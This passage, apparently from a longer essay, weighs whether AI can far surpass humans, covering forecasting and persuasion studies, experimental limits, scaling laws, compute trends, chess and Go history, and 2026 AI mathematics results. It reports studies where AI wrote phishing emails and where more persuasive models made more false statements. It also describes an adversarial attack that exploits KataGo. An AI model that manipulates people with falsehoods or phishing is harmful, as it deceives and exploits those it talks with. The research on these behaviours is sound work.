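The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most practical version of the argument from limits in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think few real-world tasks are like chess, where fast calculation lets machines far surpass people. In many other tasks, chance limits how low the error rate can go, and they argue that people are already close to that limit. They predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

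The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, shows what such a floor would look like. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. If an event's real chance is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

A forecaster's expected Brier score, where lower is better, has two parts. The first comes from the uncertainty of the event and is unavoidable, so only the second reflects the forecaster's mistakes. If an event has a real chance of 80%, a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.16, and one who says 70% expects 0.17. The perfect forecaster's advantage is only 0.01, even though the other's estimate is off by ten percentage points.

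But the unavoidable part depends on what the forecaster can find out. Suppose each event in a group has an 80% chance of happening, given what is in the newspapers. Better evidence might reveal that three-quarters of them have a 95% chance and the rest a 35% chance. The average is still 80%, but the best expected score falls from 0.16 to about 0.09. So Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that people make almost the best possible use of the evidence they consider, and a system that took in far more evidence could still do much better.

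ForecastBench, a continuing test from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI models with people on questions about events that have not yet happened, so no model can have seen the answers in training. In results published in October 2025, a group of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier tournaments, had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, where lower is better. The best AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. AI models had already overtaken the general public, and their best scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, a rate that would close the gap with superforecasters in a little over a year. In the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition held in the summer of 2025, a system from the start-up Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants.

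Much stronger models have come out since then, so these results are better evidence of what AI could do in 2025 than of what it can do now. They fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, since trained people were still ahead, but a tie would fit it too. The prediction would fail only if AI models became much better than the superforecasters, and a test that ends near parity can't show whether they would.

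People may not have reached the ceiling on forecasting accuracy. In the tournaments that the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran from 2011 to 2015, superforecasters consistently beat other volunteers who could read the same news. Before then, someone might have wrongly attributed the ordinary volunteers' errors to chance, and we could be making the same mistake about superforecasters' errors. For example, superforecasters did badly in Todd's scoring of predictions about AI progress, although one subject is a small sample and AI may be unusually hard to predict.

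### The evidence on persuasion

Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) tested something close to persuading people against their own interests. Participants earned bonuses for answering quiz questions correctly while chatting with either another person or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader tried to steer them towards a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. Human persuaders could also earn bonuses for succeeding. When the target answer was correct, Claude got participants to choose it about 89% of the time and human persuaders about 85%. When it was wrong, Claude succeeded about 46% of the time and human persuaders about 35%.

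The gap was larger for wrong answers, where there was also more room to do better. But the human persuaders were ordinary participants, while Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting is about trained people. A phishing study by Fred Heiding and colleagues (2024) is more relevant if trained persuaders are the right standard here too. They sent 101 volunteers personalised emails designed to get them to click a link. Emails that an AI system wrote and personalised by itself got 54% of recipients to click, the same as emails by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary spam. This supports the prediction, but the sample was small, and a tie with one group of experts does not show that nobody could do better.

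Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models could become more persuasive. Almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. Additional training in persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive, so the models had not already reached a limit. The most persuasive versions also made more false statements, so part of the gain may have come from making claims that an honest persuader would avoid.

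Such studies usually find modest changes of mind. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is about four times the effect earlier studies had measured for political advertisements, but most people kept their preference. People have reasons for their views and can ignore anyone they distrust, so even a perfect persuader might often fail. Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right that AI's ability to persuade people will always be limited. However, an AI only as persuasive as a good human campaigner could hold millions of personal conversations at once, which would make it far more effective than any campaigner.

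### Waiting for experiments

Even AIXI would have to wait for its observations. Genewein and colleagues point out that experiments on organisms, economies or societies have to run in real time unless someone can simulate them accurately enough. This would limit a superintelligence less if people waste many of their experiments, because it could then learn as much from fewer.

Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium, and each test takes a week. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 weeks on average, or nearly ten years. A better method is to mix half of the compounds and test the mixture. The result eliminates half of the candidates, and repeating this with those that remain identifies the right one in ten weeks, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. It is faster still to number the compounds in binary, with ten digits each, and test ten mixtures at the same time. The first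 contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. The ten results give the ten digits of the right compound's number after a single week.

Good design cuts the time from ten years to a week, assuming the compounds don't interfere with each other. No intelligence could shorten the week without a faster test or earlier evidence about the compounds. It would also need at least ten tests, because fewer yes-or-no results can't distinguish 1,000 possibilities.

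Because results vary by chance, experiments also need a minimum amount of data. If a new treatment cures 60% of patients and the old one cures 50%, a conventional trial needs about 385 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers can reduce this number by using other evidence, such as a reliable early sign of recovery, but not by thinking harder about the same results.

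Sometimes the necessary experiments have already taken place. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of papers described how fish oil affects the blood, while another described the opposite changes in patients with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. The two groups hardly cited each other. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial in 1989 found that it helped some patients. A machine that could read every paper might find many such connections, but doctors would still have to test them.

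How far an intelligence could surpass people therefore differs greatly between fields. Mathematicians rarely have to wait for experiments or other physical processes, so a faster and better mathematician could get very far ahead. For a drug meant to prevent dementia thirty years later, a superintelligence might choose a much better candidate than people would and find early signs that it was working, but direct proof that it prevented dementia would still take thirty years.

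## Whether the returns to scale run out

Much of the recent progress in AI has come from using more compute. If each improvement costs more than the last, progress could stop because nobody can afford the next one, even if physics and logic allow a much better mind.

Returns to scale can diminish with or without a ceiling on the total gain. Suppose the first tenfold increase in compute raises a system's score by 10 points, and each further increase adds half as much as the one before (5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on). The total gain never exceeds 20 points, so the system has a ceiling. If the nth increase instead adds 10 ÷ n points (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), there is no ceiling, but a total gain of 40 points takes 31 tenfold increases, and nobody will ever have 10³¹ times as much compute. A ceiling near the human level that applied to every possible system would refute the in-principle claim, while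 diminishing returns without a ceiling threaten only the attainability claim. It can be hard to tell which pattern progress is following, since after four increases the total gains in these two examples are 18.75 and 20.8 points.

### How error falls as compute grows

A scaling law is a fitted formula relating a model's error to its size, data and compute. In its simplest form, for compute alone, it is

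reducible error = A × C^(−a)

where C is the training compute, A is a constant, and a larger exponent a means that error falls faster. The reducible error is whatever lies above a floor that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. No intelligence could always guess what name a novelist will give a character, so this floor is a limit on predicting text and not on intelligence in general.

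If the exponent a is 0.05, halving the reducible error takes about a million times as much compute (2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰). Halving it again multiplies the compute by another million, for a total factor of about a trillion. Under the formula, more compute always reduces the error, but the amount needed rises very steeply.

The value of 0.05 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which found that error followed such a formula closely over a huge range of compute. Its formula has no floor, so the exponent describes the total error, though the paper acknowledges that improvement must flatten out before the error reaches zero. *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) included a floor and got an exponent of 0.091, which means that halving the reducible error takes about 2,000 times as much compute. The two exponents measure different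 things, so the second result doesn't show that returns have improved since 2020.

Bu and colleagues at Meta showed that the scaling formula still works. They fitted it to models with between 1.2 and 4.2 billion adjustable numbers, and it predicted the error of a model with 7 billion to within 0.5% throughout training. That is a modest step up in size, and the largest current models are far bigger. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes scaling laws as local empirical models, whose exponents can differ from one range to another. Scaling laws also assume that data grow along with compute. If developers run out of new text and have to repeat or paraphrase old text, the benefit eventually levels off, according to *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026).

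### Small drops in error and large gains in skill

Prediction error does not measure ability, so needing a million times the compute to halve the error does not show that ability grows as slowly. The error for each word is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The overall error is the average over all the words, most of which are either easy or impossible to predict.

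Suppose that one word in a thousand is the answer to a hard problem, and that a better model raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 90%. The error on those words falls from 4.6 to 0.1, but the average over all words falls by only 0.0045. If the average was 2, it has improved by about 0.2%. The model has gone from almost always failing at hard problems to usually solving them, but the average error, which is what the scaling law describes, has barely changed. A model could also lower its average error by getting better at predicting punctuation, without getting better at hard problems.

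Long tasks can magnify small improvements. If a task has 200 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a system that gets 2% of steps wrong completes the task 1.8% of the time. Halving the error rate to 1% raises this to 13%, and halving it again raises it to 37%.

Scaling laws do not settle how ability grows. Genewein and colleagues think progress will be slow if a steady rise in ability requires effective compute to grow exponentially, and exponential if ability grows in proportion to effective compute. They think either case is possible, as is anything in between. They also note that some abilities that seem to appear suddenly may have grown smoothly and look sudden only because of how researchers score them.

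### Reinforcement learning and compute at the time of use

The curves for reinforcement learning do level off. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time training models, mostly on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They measured the share of attempts that succeeded on 1,000 problems kept out of the training, and found that it followed an S-shaped curve:

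gain so far = largest possible gain × 1 ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

Here C is the compute used so far, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, the model has made 75% of its possible gain after using three times M, and 90% after nine times M. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours accurately predicted the results up to 100,000.

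However, the ceiling depended on the method. When Khatri and colleagues made one part of the calculation more precise, the success rate at which the curve would level off rose from 52% to 61%, so extrapolating from the less precise version would have put the limit too low. A larger model also had a higher ceiling. Many other changes only helped the model approach the same ceiling faster. The flattening is therefore real, but a ceiling estimated for one recipe and one model may not hold for others.

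The newest evidence is less clear. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, give theoretical reasons to expect either an S-shaped curve or a log-linear one, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Their fitted curves predicted later training better for some training problems and test subjects than for others. They also found that after training, a model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24. This suggests one reason gains might level off, since a model that already uses its best strategy nearly every time can gain little from choosing better.

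Test-time compute, the compute used when somebody runs the finished model, can be increased for one problem at a time. Training a model a thousand times longer is a huge investment, but its owner can let it think a thousand times longer about one important theorem without raising the cost of answering everyday questions. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) reports that regularities like those in pretraining may hold for test-time compute too. Training and test-time compute also compete. As Genewein and colleagues point out, a very large model may be too expensive to run for long, so model sizes may grow more slowly in future.

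Falling costs offset the rising price. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year even if investment stops growing. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. The prices companies charge for reaching a given benchmark score have fallen faster, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year in one study and 13 in another, though competition explains part of the fall.

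### How long a million times more compute would take

Effective compute is compute adjusted for better algorithms, so halving the computation needed for a result counts as doubling compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth by multiplying three yearly trends. Each dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute as the year before, investment in hardware grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms need a third as much compute for the same result. The product is 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to 10.

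At that rate, effective compute grows a millionfold in six years. The table also shows how long that growth would take if some of the trends stopped.

| Trends that continue | Growth per year | Years to 2,000 times | Years to a million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 10 times | 3.3 | 6 |
| Chips and algorithms | 4.5 times | 5 | 9 |
| Algorithms only | 3 times | 7 | 13 |
| Chips only | 1.5 times | 19 | 34 |

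If all three trends continued indefinitely, each halving of the reducible error would take as long as the last, even though it would need a million times more compute. Progress can therefore be steady despite steeply diminishing returns to compute, as long as compute grows exponentially. The important question is how long that growth can continue.

Spending will be the first trend to slow. If investment starts at $500 billion a year and grows by a factor of 2.5 annually, it reaches about $122 trillion after six years, roughly the output of the world economy. Growth at this rate therefore can't last much longer. How far spending can rise before then depends on how much money AI earns, which Genewein and colleagues consider hard to predict.

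Electricity imposes a similar limit. If the energy efficiency of chips improves only as fast as their price falls, power use grows in line with spending. A site that uses one gigawatt now and grows 2.5-fold each year would need more electricity after nine years than the world currently generates. Developers can reduce the energy needed with sparse models, which use only part of the network for each word.

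**Chips** have improved for six decades, but the methods behind that improvement are reaching their limits. Engineers made chips cheaper and faster mainly by shrinking transistors, and the smallest are now only about ten times as wide as an atom. A new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Faster processors also hardly help when chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

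**Algorithms** are the most uncertain of the three. Each year, matching the best image-recognition result of 2012 has taken about a third as much compute as the year before, and some estimates for recent language models put the yearly saving at a factor of six. Most of the saving comes from many small improvements. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) shows that the three trends are not independent. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little data. Correcting this mistake saves more compute in bigger training runs, so some of the measured progress in algorithms depends on growth in compute. If spending levels off, progress in algorithms may slow too, and the second row of the table would be too optimistic.

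Effective compute could plausibly grow a million-fold within about a decade, but this is far from certain. A trillion-fold increase would need the trends in chips and algorithms to continue for roughly two decades, with little help from rising budgets. No law of nature rules out the million-fold increase, but the cost of each further step could keep people from going very far beyond that.

### The case against rapid growth

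The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most detailed case that growth will slow. His *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He grants for the sake of argument that AI might approach human intelligence, and he does not claim that explosive growth is physically impossible. Some of his five arguments concern only the speed of progress, while others also bear on how far it could go.

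Thorstad first argues that the singularity hypothesis is an extraordinary claim and so requires extraordinary evidence. Growth of 2% a year would take almost 350 years to multiply anything by a thousand, so the hypothesis needs much faster growth that continues for a long time. He gives the example of a 1960 model that fitted the history of world population and implied an infinite population by 2026. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that simply extend a trend, such as the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute. But his argument mostly concerns speed, since someone who expects AI to far surpass people over two centuries doesn't need to assume explosive growth.

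Bottlenecks also mainly affect speed. If nine-tenths of the work in a process becomes instantaneous and the rest can't get any faster, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. AI research depends on mines, factories and power stations, and one slow part can delay the rest. But a bottleneck lowers the level that AI eventually reaches only if nobody can ever remove it. Algorithms could be such a bottleneck, since Thorstad suggests that they may already be close to the best possible. However, the compute they need is still falling, which is evidence that they haven't reached that point.

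The argument from physical constraints is that finite resources and the laws of physics limit how capable any machine can eventually become. Thorstad uses it to explain why growth will slow. It gives much weaker support to the claim that machines can't far surpass people, because the physical limits on computation are vastly above the brain's level. The limits on present chips are closer to the brain's level, but they apply to only one technology.

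### Ideas get harder to find

His most important argument is that discoveries get harder to make over time, as fish in a pond get harder to catch once the easy ones are gone. Drug companies got more than 40 approved drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields slowed.

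Computer chips are the example closest to AI. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If each step of progress in AI takes more research than the last, further progress could become unaffordable at some level. This argument therefore bears on the attainability claim as well as on speed.

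Genewein and colleagues reply that the number of researchers could grow much faster if they were AI systems. Training more human scientists takes years and costs a lot, but a company with AI systems as good as its scientists could run 18 times as many copies within hours by taking chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the same budget would pay for 18 times as many artificial researchers after little more than a year. They admit that this estimate is slightly too generous, because part of the tenfold growth comes from bigger budgets. Without the budget growth, it would take about two years.

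An 18-fold rise between 1971 and 2014 is only about 7% a year. Effective compute would grow much faster than that even if spending stopped rising. Thorstad argues that problems get harder no matter who works on them. He is right, but extra researchers can compensate if their number grows fast enough. This argument is weaker for research that depends on slow or expensive experiments, because extra researchers do not make the experiments faster or cheaper.

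It also assumes that more researchers can make up for less able ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that standard economic models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds this implausible. If some steps in AI research require the best human scientists, a million copies of an average researcher could leave those steps as slow as before.

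Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, could offset diminishing returns because each improvement also increases the capacity for research. This depends on whether that capacity grows faster than the amount of research needed for the next improvement. In Tadepalli's model, which holds hardware and the number of human researchers fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if AI systems take over new research tasks and become more efficient at their existing ones quickly enough. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of his simulations, but the model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, which could slow progress further. Even explosive growth would probably end in a plateau, as Ord expects, though perhaps at a level many orders of magnitude higher. The in-principle claim is only that far greater intelligence is possible. It doesn't depend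 on recursive self-improvement, because people could in principle build such a system without help from AI.

### Does intelligence grow more slowly than compute?

Thorstad's remaining argument is the most relevant to how intelligent a system could eventually become. The number of transistors in the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, which found that performance in each field improved only linearly while the compute used grew exponentially.

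The pattern is real, but whether progress follows a straight line depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic, so when a rating rises in a straight line, the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Straight-line progress can also go far past the human level if it continues long enough. The argument refutes the view that compute itself is a measure of intelligence, but it doesn't show that large gains are out of reach.

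Thorstad invites his opponents to find a plausible measure that has grown exponentially. One candidate now is the length of the software and research tasks that the best AI models complete with a 50% success rate. Tadepalli reports that this length has doubled every four to seven months on tests by the evaluation group METR, which means it has multiplied by between 3.3 and 8 each year. If effective compute grew tenfold a year over the same period, task length grew more slowly than compute, as Thorstad would predict, but still exponentially.

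Thorstad also challenges Chalmers's argument that growth would continue almost automatically. Chalmers proposes that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a 10% gain always led to another 10% gain, ability would eventually pass any level. But if the gains started at 10% and each was half the previous one, the total gain would never exceed about 21%. Chalmers's evidence is that Turing was only somewhat more able than an average person, yet he designed a computer while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy ideas were still available. It is too little evidence for a rule that has to hold far above the human level.

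### When a curve flattens

Arle argued in 2025 that intelligence approaches an upper asymptote, a level it can get ever closer to but never pass. If he were right, we would expect scores to rise quickly and then level off, but scores could also level off for several other reasons.

The most common reason scores level off is that the test has become too easy. No model can score more than 100%, so the scores of any successful series of models eventually flatten. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that benchmarks designed to stay difficult for years can become saturated within months, after which they no longer distinguish one system from another. A model that improves from 98% to 99.8% gains less than two points but makes a tenth as many mistakes. Errors in the test can make scores level off even earlier, since a perfect system scores only 95% if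 5% of the official answers are wrong.

A harder test can distinguish between these explanations. If the models have reached a limit on intelligence, their scores should stop rising on the harder test too, well short of full marks. If the old test was too easy, newer models should keep scoring higher on the harder one.

Even a plateau well below a perfect score may reflect only the training method. For example, making one calculation in reinforcement learning more precise raised the plateau from 52% to 61%. The flattening would be evidence of a limit on intelligence itself only if it persisted across harder tests, larger models and different training methods. To count against superintelligence, it would also have to occur near the human level, because a curve can level off far above that level.

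## What happened in fields where machines have passed humans

If something about the human level made further progress difficult, machines would improve more slowly as they reached it. Test scores are poor evidence of such a slowdown, because they flatten near 100% even if ability keeps improving. Chess and Go are better evidence, because their ratings have no fixed maximum and people had studied both games for centuries before machines could play them.

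### Chess

| Year | Program | Result | Approximate rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Mac Hack VI | Beat a club player in a tournament | 1,500 |
| 1983 | Belle | Reached master level | 2,250 |
| 1988 | Deep Thought | Beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen | 2,550 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | Beat the world champion, Kasparov | 2,800 |
| 2025 | Stockfish | Far stronger than any person | 3,600 |

Chess programs took 30 years to go from club player to champion, gaining about 43 rating points a year. Over the next 28 years they gained about 800 more, or a little under 30 a year. Progress slowed somewhat but continued far past the human level. The slowdown is probably due in part to draws. Chess is probably a draw with perfect play, so two very strong programs draw most of their games, and the better one has few chances to raise its rating.

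The highest chess rating any person has achieved is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, in 2014. The chess program Stockfish is rated about 700 points higher, which implies odds of more than 50 to 1 in its favour. The exact figure is unreliable because testers calculate programs' ratings from games against other programs, but no grandmaster now expects to win a match against Stockfish.

Faster hardware explains only some of the improvement in chess programs. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second on specially built chips. In 2009, Pocket Fritz 4 examined fewer than 20,000 a second on a mobile phone, yet it won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw, performing at about the level of the best grandmasters. Programmers had found much better ways to choose which moves to examine and to judge the resulting positions.

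People remained useful partners to chess programs for some years after Deep Blue's victory. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little.

### Go

In Go, the weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, and the number needed for an even game measures the gap between the players. In 1998 Martin Müller, a computer scientist and strong amateur, gave a leading program 29 extra stones and still won. By 2008 a program could beat a professional with nine extra stones, and by 2013 with four. DeepMind's AlphaGo then beat three professionals without any extra stones: the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, the great Korean player Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, and the world's top-ranked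 player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in May 2017.

Go programs took about 30 years to go from beginner to champion, but only 19 months to go from beating Fan Hui to beating Ke Jie. DeepMind rated the version that beat Fan Hui at 3,144 and the one that beat Lee at 3,739. By October 2017, AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, had reached 5,185. The best people were at roughly 3,650, so AlphaGo passed them about a quarter of the way through its two-year rise from 3,144 to 5,185.

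Go also shows that people can badly misjudge how much room is left for improvement. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals had played since 1950. Their play had hardly improved in the decades before 2016, but it got better soon after AlphaGo beat Lee. Someone who saw only the earlier data might have concluded that professionals were close to the best possible play.

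### How an amateur beat a superhuman program

In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could easily beat their program. It got KataGo to build a ring around a group of its opponent's stones, then surrounded the ring. KataGo played as if the ring were safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help. Other leading programs had the same weakness.

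Tom Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against this weakness. KataGo's developers had added positions of this kind to its training. Tseng's team trained the program repeatedly against new attackers and tried a different type of network. These defences helped against known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won most of their games against all three versions.

A machine can therefore be far better than people on average and still make a mistake that an ordinary player would notice. The comparison is a little unfair, because KataGo's attackers could practise against a fixed copy of it for as long as they liked. Nobody can do that to Ke Jie, so nobody knows how many similar weaknesses he has. But he would probably watch for the trick after losing to it once, whereas KataGo does not learn between games and keeps losing in the same way. Repeating a mistake like this would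 be a serious weakness in a system that people relied on for important decisions.

### Mathematics in fourteen months

In July 2025 the best AI model solved about 5% of Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a revised version, including the last problem still unsolved by AI, and Epoch declared the tier saturated (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, September 2026).

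It is hard to say when models passed the human level on this test, because few mathematicians could solve problems from so many specialities. Epoch held a competition in 2025 with a sample of mostly easier FrontierMath problems. Teams of experts and outstanding students solved 19% of them on average in four and a half hours, and at least one team solved 35%. People with more time would have done better. But however one defines the range of human ability on this test, the models crossed it in a little over a year, while chess programs took decades to cross the human range in chess.

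FrontierMath problems have known answers, so even a perfect score doesn't show that a model can discover anything. Open problems are a better test of that, and AI systems solved many of them in 2026. Some of that year's AI work mainly shows speed. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how its model Claude translated the theorem's existing proof into Lean in about eleven days in August. A human project to formalise much of the same proof had begun in 2024 with funding for five years.

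Other results depended on finding one object among a huge number of possibilities. The Jacobian conjecture stated that certain systems of polynomial formulas can always be reversed by other polynomial formulas, so a single counterexample was enough to disprove it. Checking a counterexample to such a conjecture is far easier than finding one. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge disproved the conjecture with Claude Fable 5, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, and independent mathematicians confirmed the result. Another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had suggested the problem.

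### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many prime numbers are below any number x. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, implies that the error in this estimate grows hardly faster than the square root of x. A weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, requires only that the error grow no faster than x raised to some fixed power below 1, such as 0.99. For x = 10²⁰, the square root is 10¹⁰, while x^0.99 is about 6 × 10¹⁹.

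All 650 ideas in Claude's first attempt at the full Riemann hypothesis failed. A second round of work produced a different result, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Anthropic described this result as an unintended by-product that extended mathematicians' existing ideas.

OpenAI's models proved the weaker version in October, among 377 results the company announced on one day. Number theorists have since worked through the proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts, but this one relied on hidden connections between old ones. It drew partly on techniques that Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn had pioneered, and Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

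Lerchner argues that machines can rearrange human concepts but can't form new ones. Even if he is right, combining known concepts was enough to prove something that experts had thought out of reach. A machine with this limit could still get very far ahead of people in mathematics.

On 20 November Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. In a letter quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he decided to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting and guided the work to the right version of the full problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

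His main example concerns Sergei Stepanov's method for counting the solutions of certain equations. It constructs a polynomial that equals zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero m times over, there are at most d ÷ m solutions. For example, if the degree is 1,000 and each solution is a zero 50 times over, there are at most 20 solutions. Repeated zeros are easy to define here because one can differentiate a polynomial, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

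Claude proposed using a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each link would replace one repetition. The number of links would be the square root of the size of the numbers involved, or about 1,000 for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this line to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". If other experts agree after studying the proof, it will be better evidence of original thinking than the October result.

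Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have proved the hypothesis alone, because an exceptional mathematician guided it for months. Alpöge's own account supports the claim that his guidance mattered, but it does not show that every major result needs such guidance. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, raises the separate problem that nobody can yet read the proof. Alpöge estimates that it would fill about 60,000 pages of ordinary mathematical prose (he admitted that his earlier figure of over 250,000 was a joke). At 20 pages a day, that would take more than eight years to read, though Alpöge thinks most of it will prove unnecessary.

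The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede say in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that an argument is not a proof if it gives people no understanding. Mathematicians do want understanding, and this proof has so far given them little. But however "proof" is defined, the system helped establish a truth that people had failed to establish for more than 160 years. The October result also shows that experts can sometimes extract the ideas from a machine's proof.

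### Exotic spheres and elliptic curves

Two weeks later OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Topologists treat two spaces as the same if one can be stretched into the other without tearing or gluing. A stricter standard requires the change to be smooth, meaning that it can be differentiated any number of times in both directions. Michael Freedman proved in 1982 that any four-dimensional space with certain basic properties of a sphere is the same as the ordinary sphere by the looser standard. The conjecture was that every smooth space of this kind is also the same by the stricter one.

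To disprove it, mathematicians have to construct a space and show that no smooth change turns it into the ordinary sphere. They show this with an invariant, a quantity that is the same for spaces that match smoothly, so spaces with different values can't match. People had proposed many possible counterexamples, but no invariant had distinguished any of them from the ordinary sphere.

OpenAI published six papers, about 465 pages in all, that approach the problem in two ways. 杨's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that one approach uses Khovanov homology, an invariant from the study of knots, and the other uses gauge theory, from physics. The accompanying Lean proof of the central theorem takes a different route from the papers. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the proof checker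 accepted the Lean proof. The papers also construct infinitely many such spheres, a result the Lean proof does not cover.

新智元's *王炸！OpenAI官宣攻克四维庞加莱猜想，难度比肩黎曼猜想* (2026) notes that the papers list OpenAI as their only author, and the company credits an internal model with the construction. People had built the tools, though. In 2024, Qiuyu Ren and Michael Willis had used a closely related version of Khovanov homology to distinguish other four-dimensional spaces. The model found a space on which such tools worked and proved that they did. Speed alone is not enough for that, since no computer can try every smooth change. Until topologists have studied the papers, it will be hard to say how much in them is new and how much is an unexpected use of old ideas.

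Progress on elliptic curves has been slower. These are equations such as y² = x³ − 2, which has the solution x = 3, y = 5. Solutions in whole numbers or fractions can be combined to get more. Combining this one with itself gives x = 1.29, y = −0.383, and repeating the process, changing the sign of y where needed, gives every such solution. One starting solution is enough, so the curve has rank 1. A curve of rank 30 would need 30 independent starting solutions.

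Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November 2026. Nobody knows yet whether ranks can grow without limit. The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, so the gains seem to have come from search rather than a new idea. People had needed 18 years to raise the record from 28 to 29, so this progress was slow only compared with the proofs from the same months.

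### Work without an answer key

Models do much worse when their work has to satisfy a person. The coding company Cognition released *FrontierCode 2.0* in October 2026 to measure whether the maintainer of a software project would accept a model's changes. A change can pass every automated test and still be hard to read, duplicate existing code or solve the wrong problem. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%, in the comparison Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

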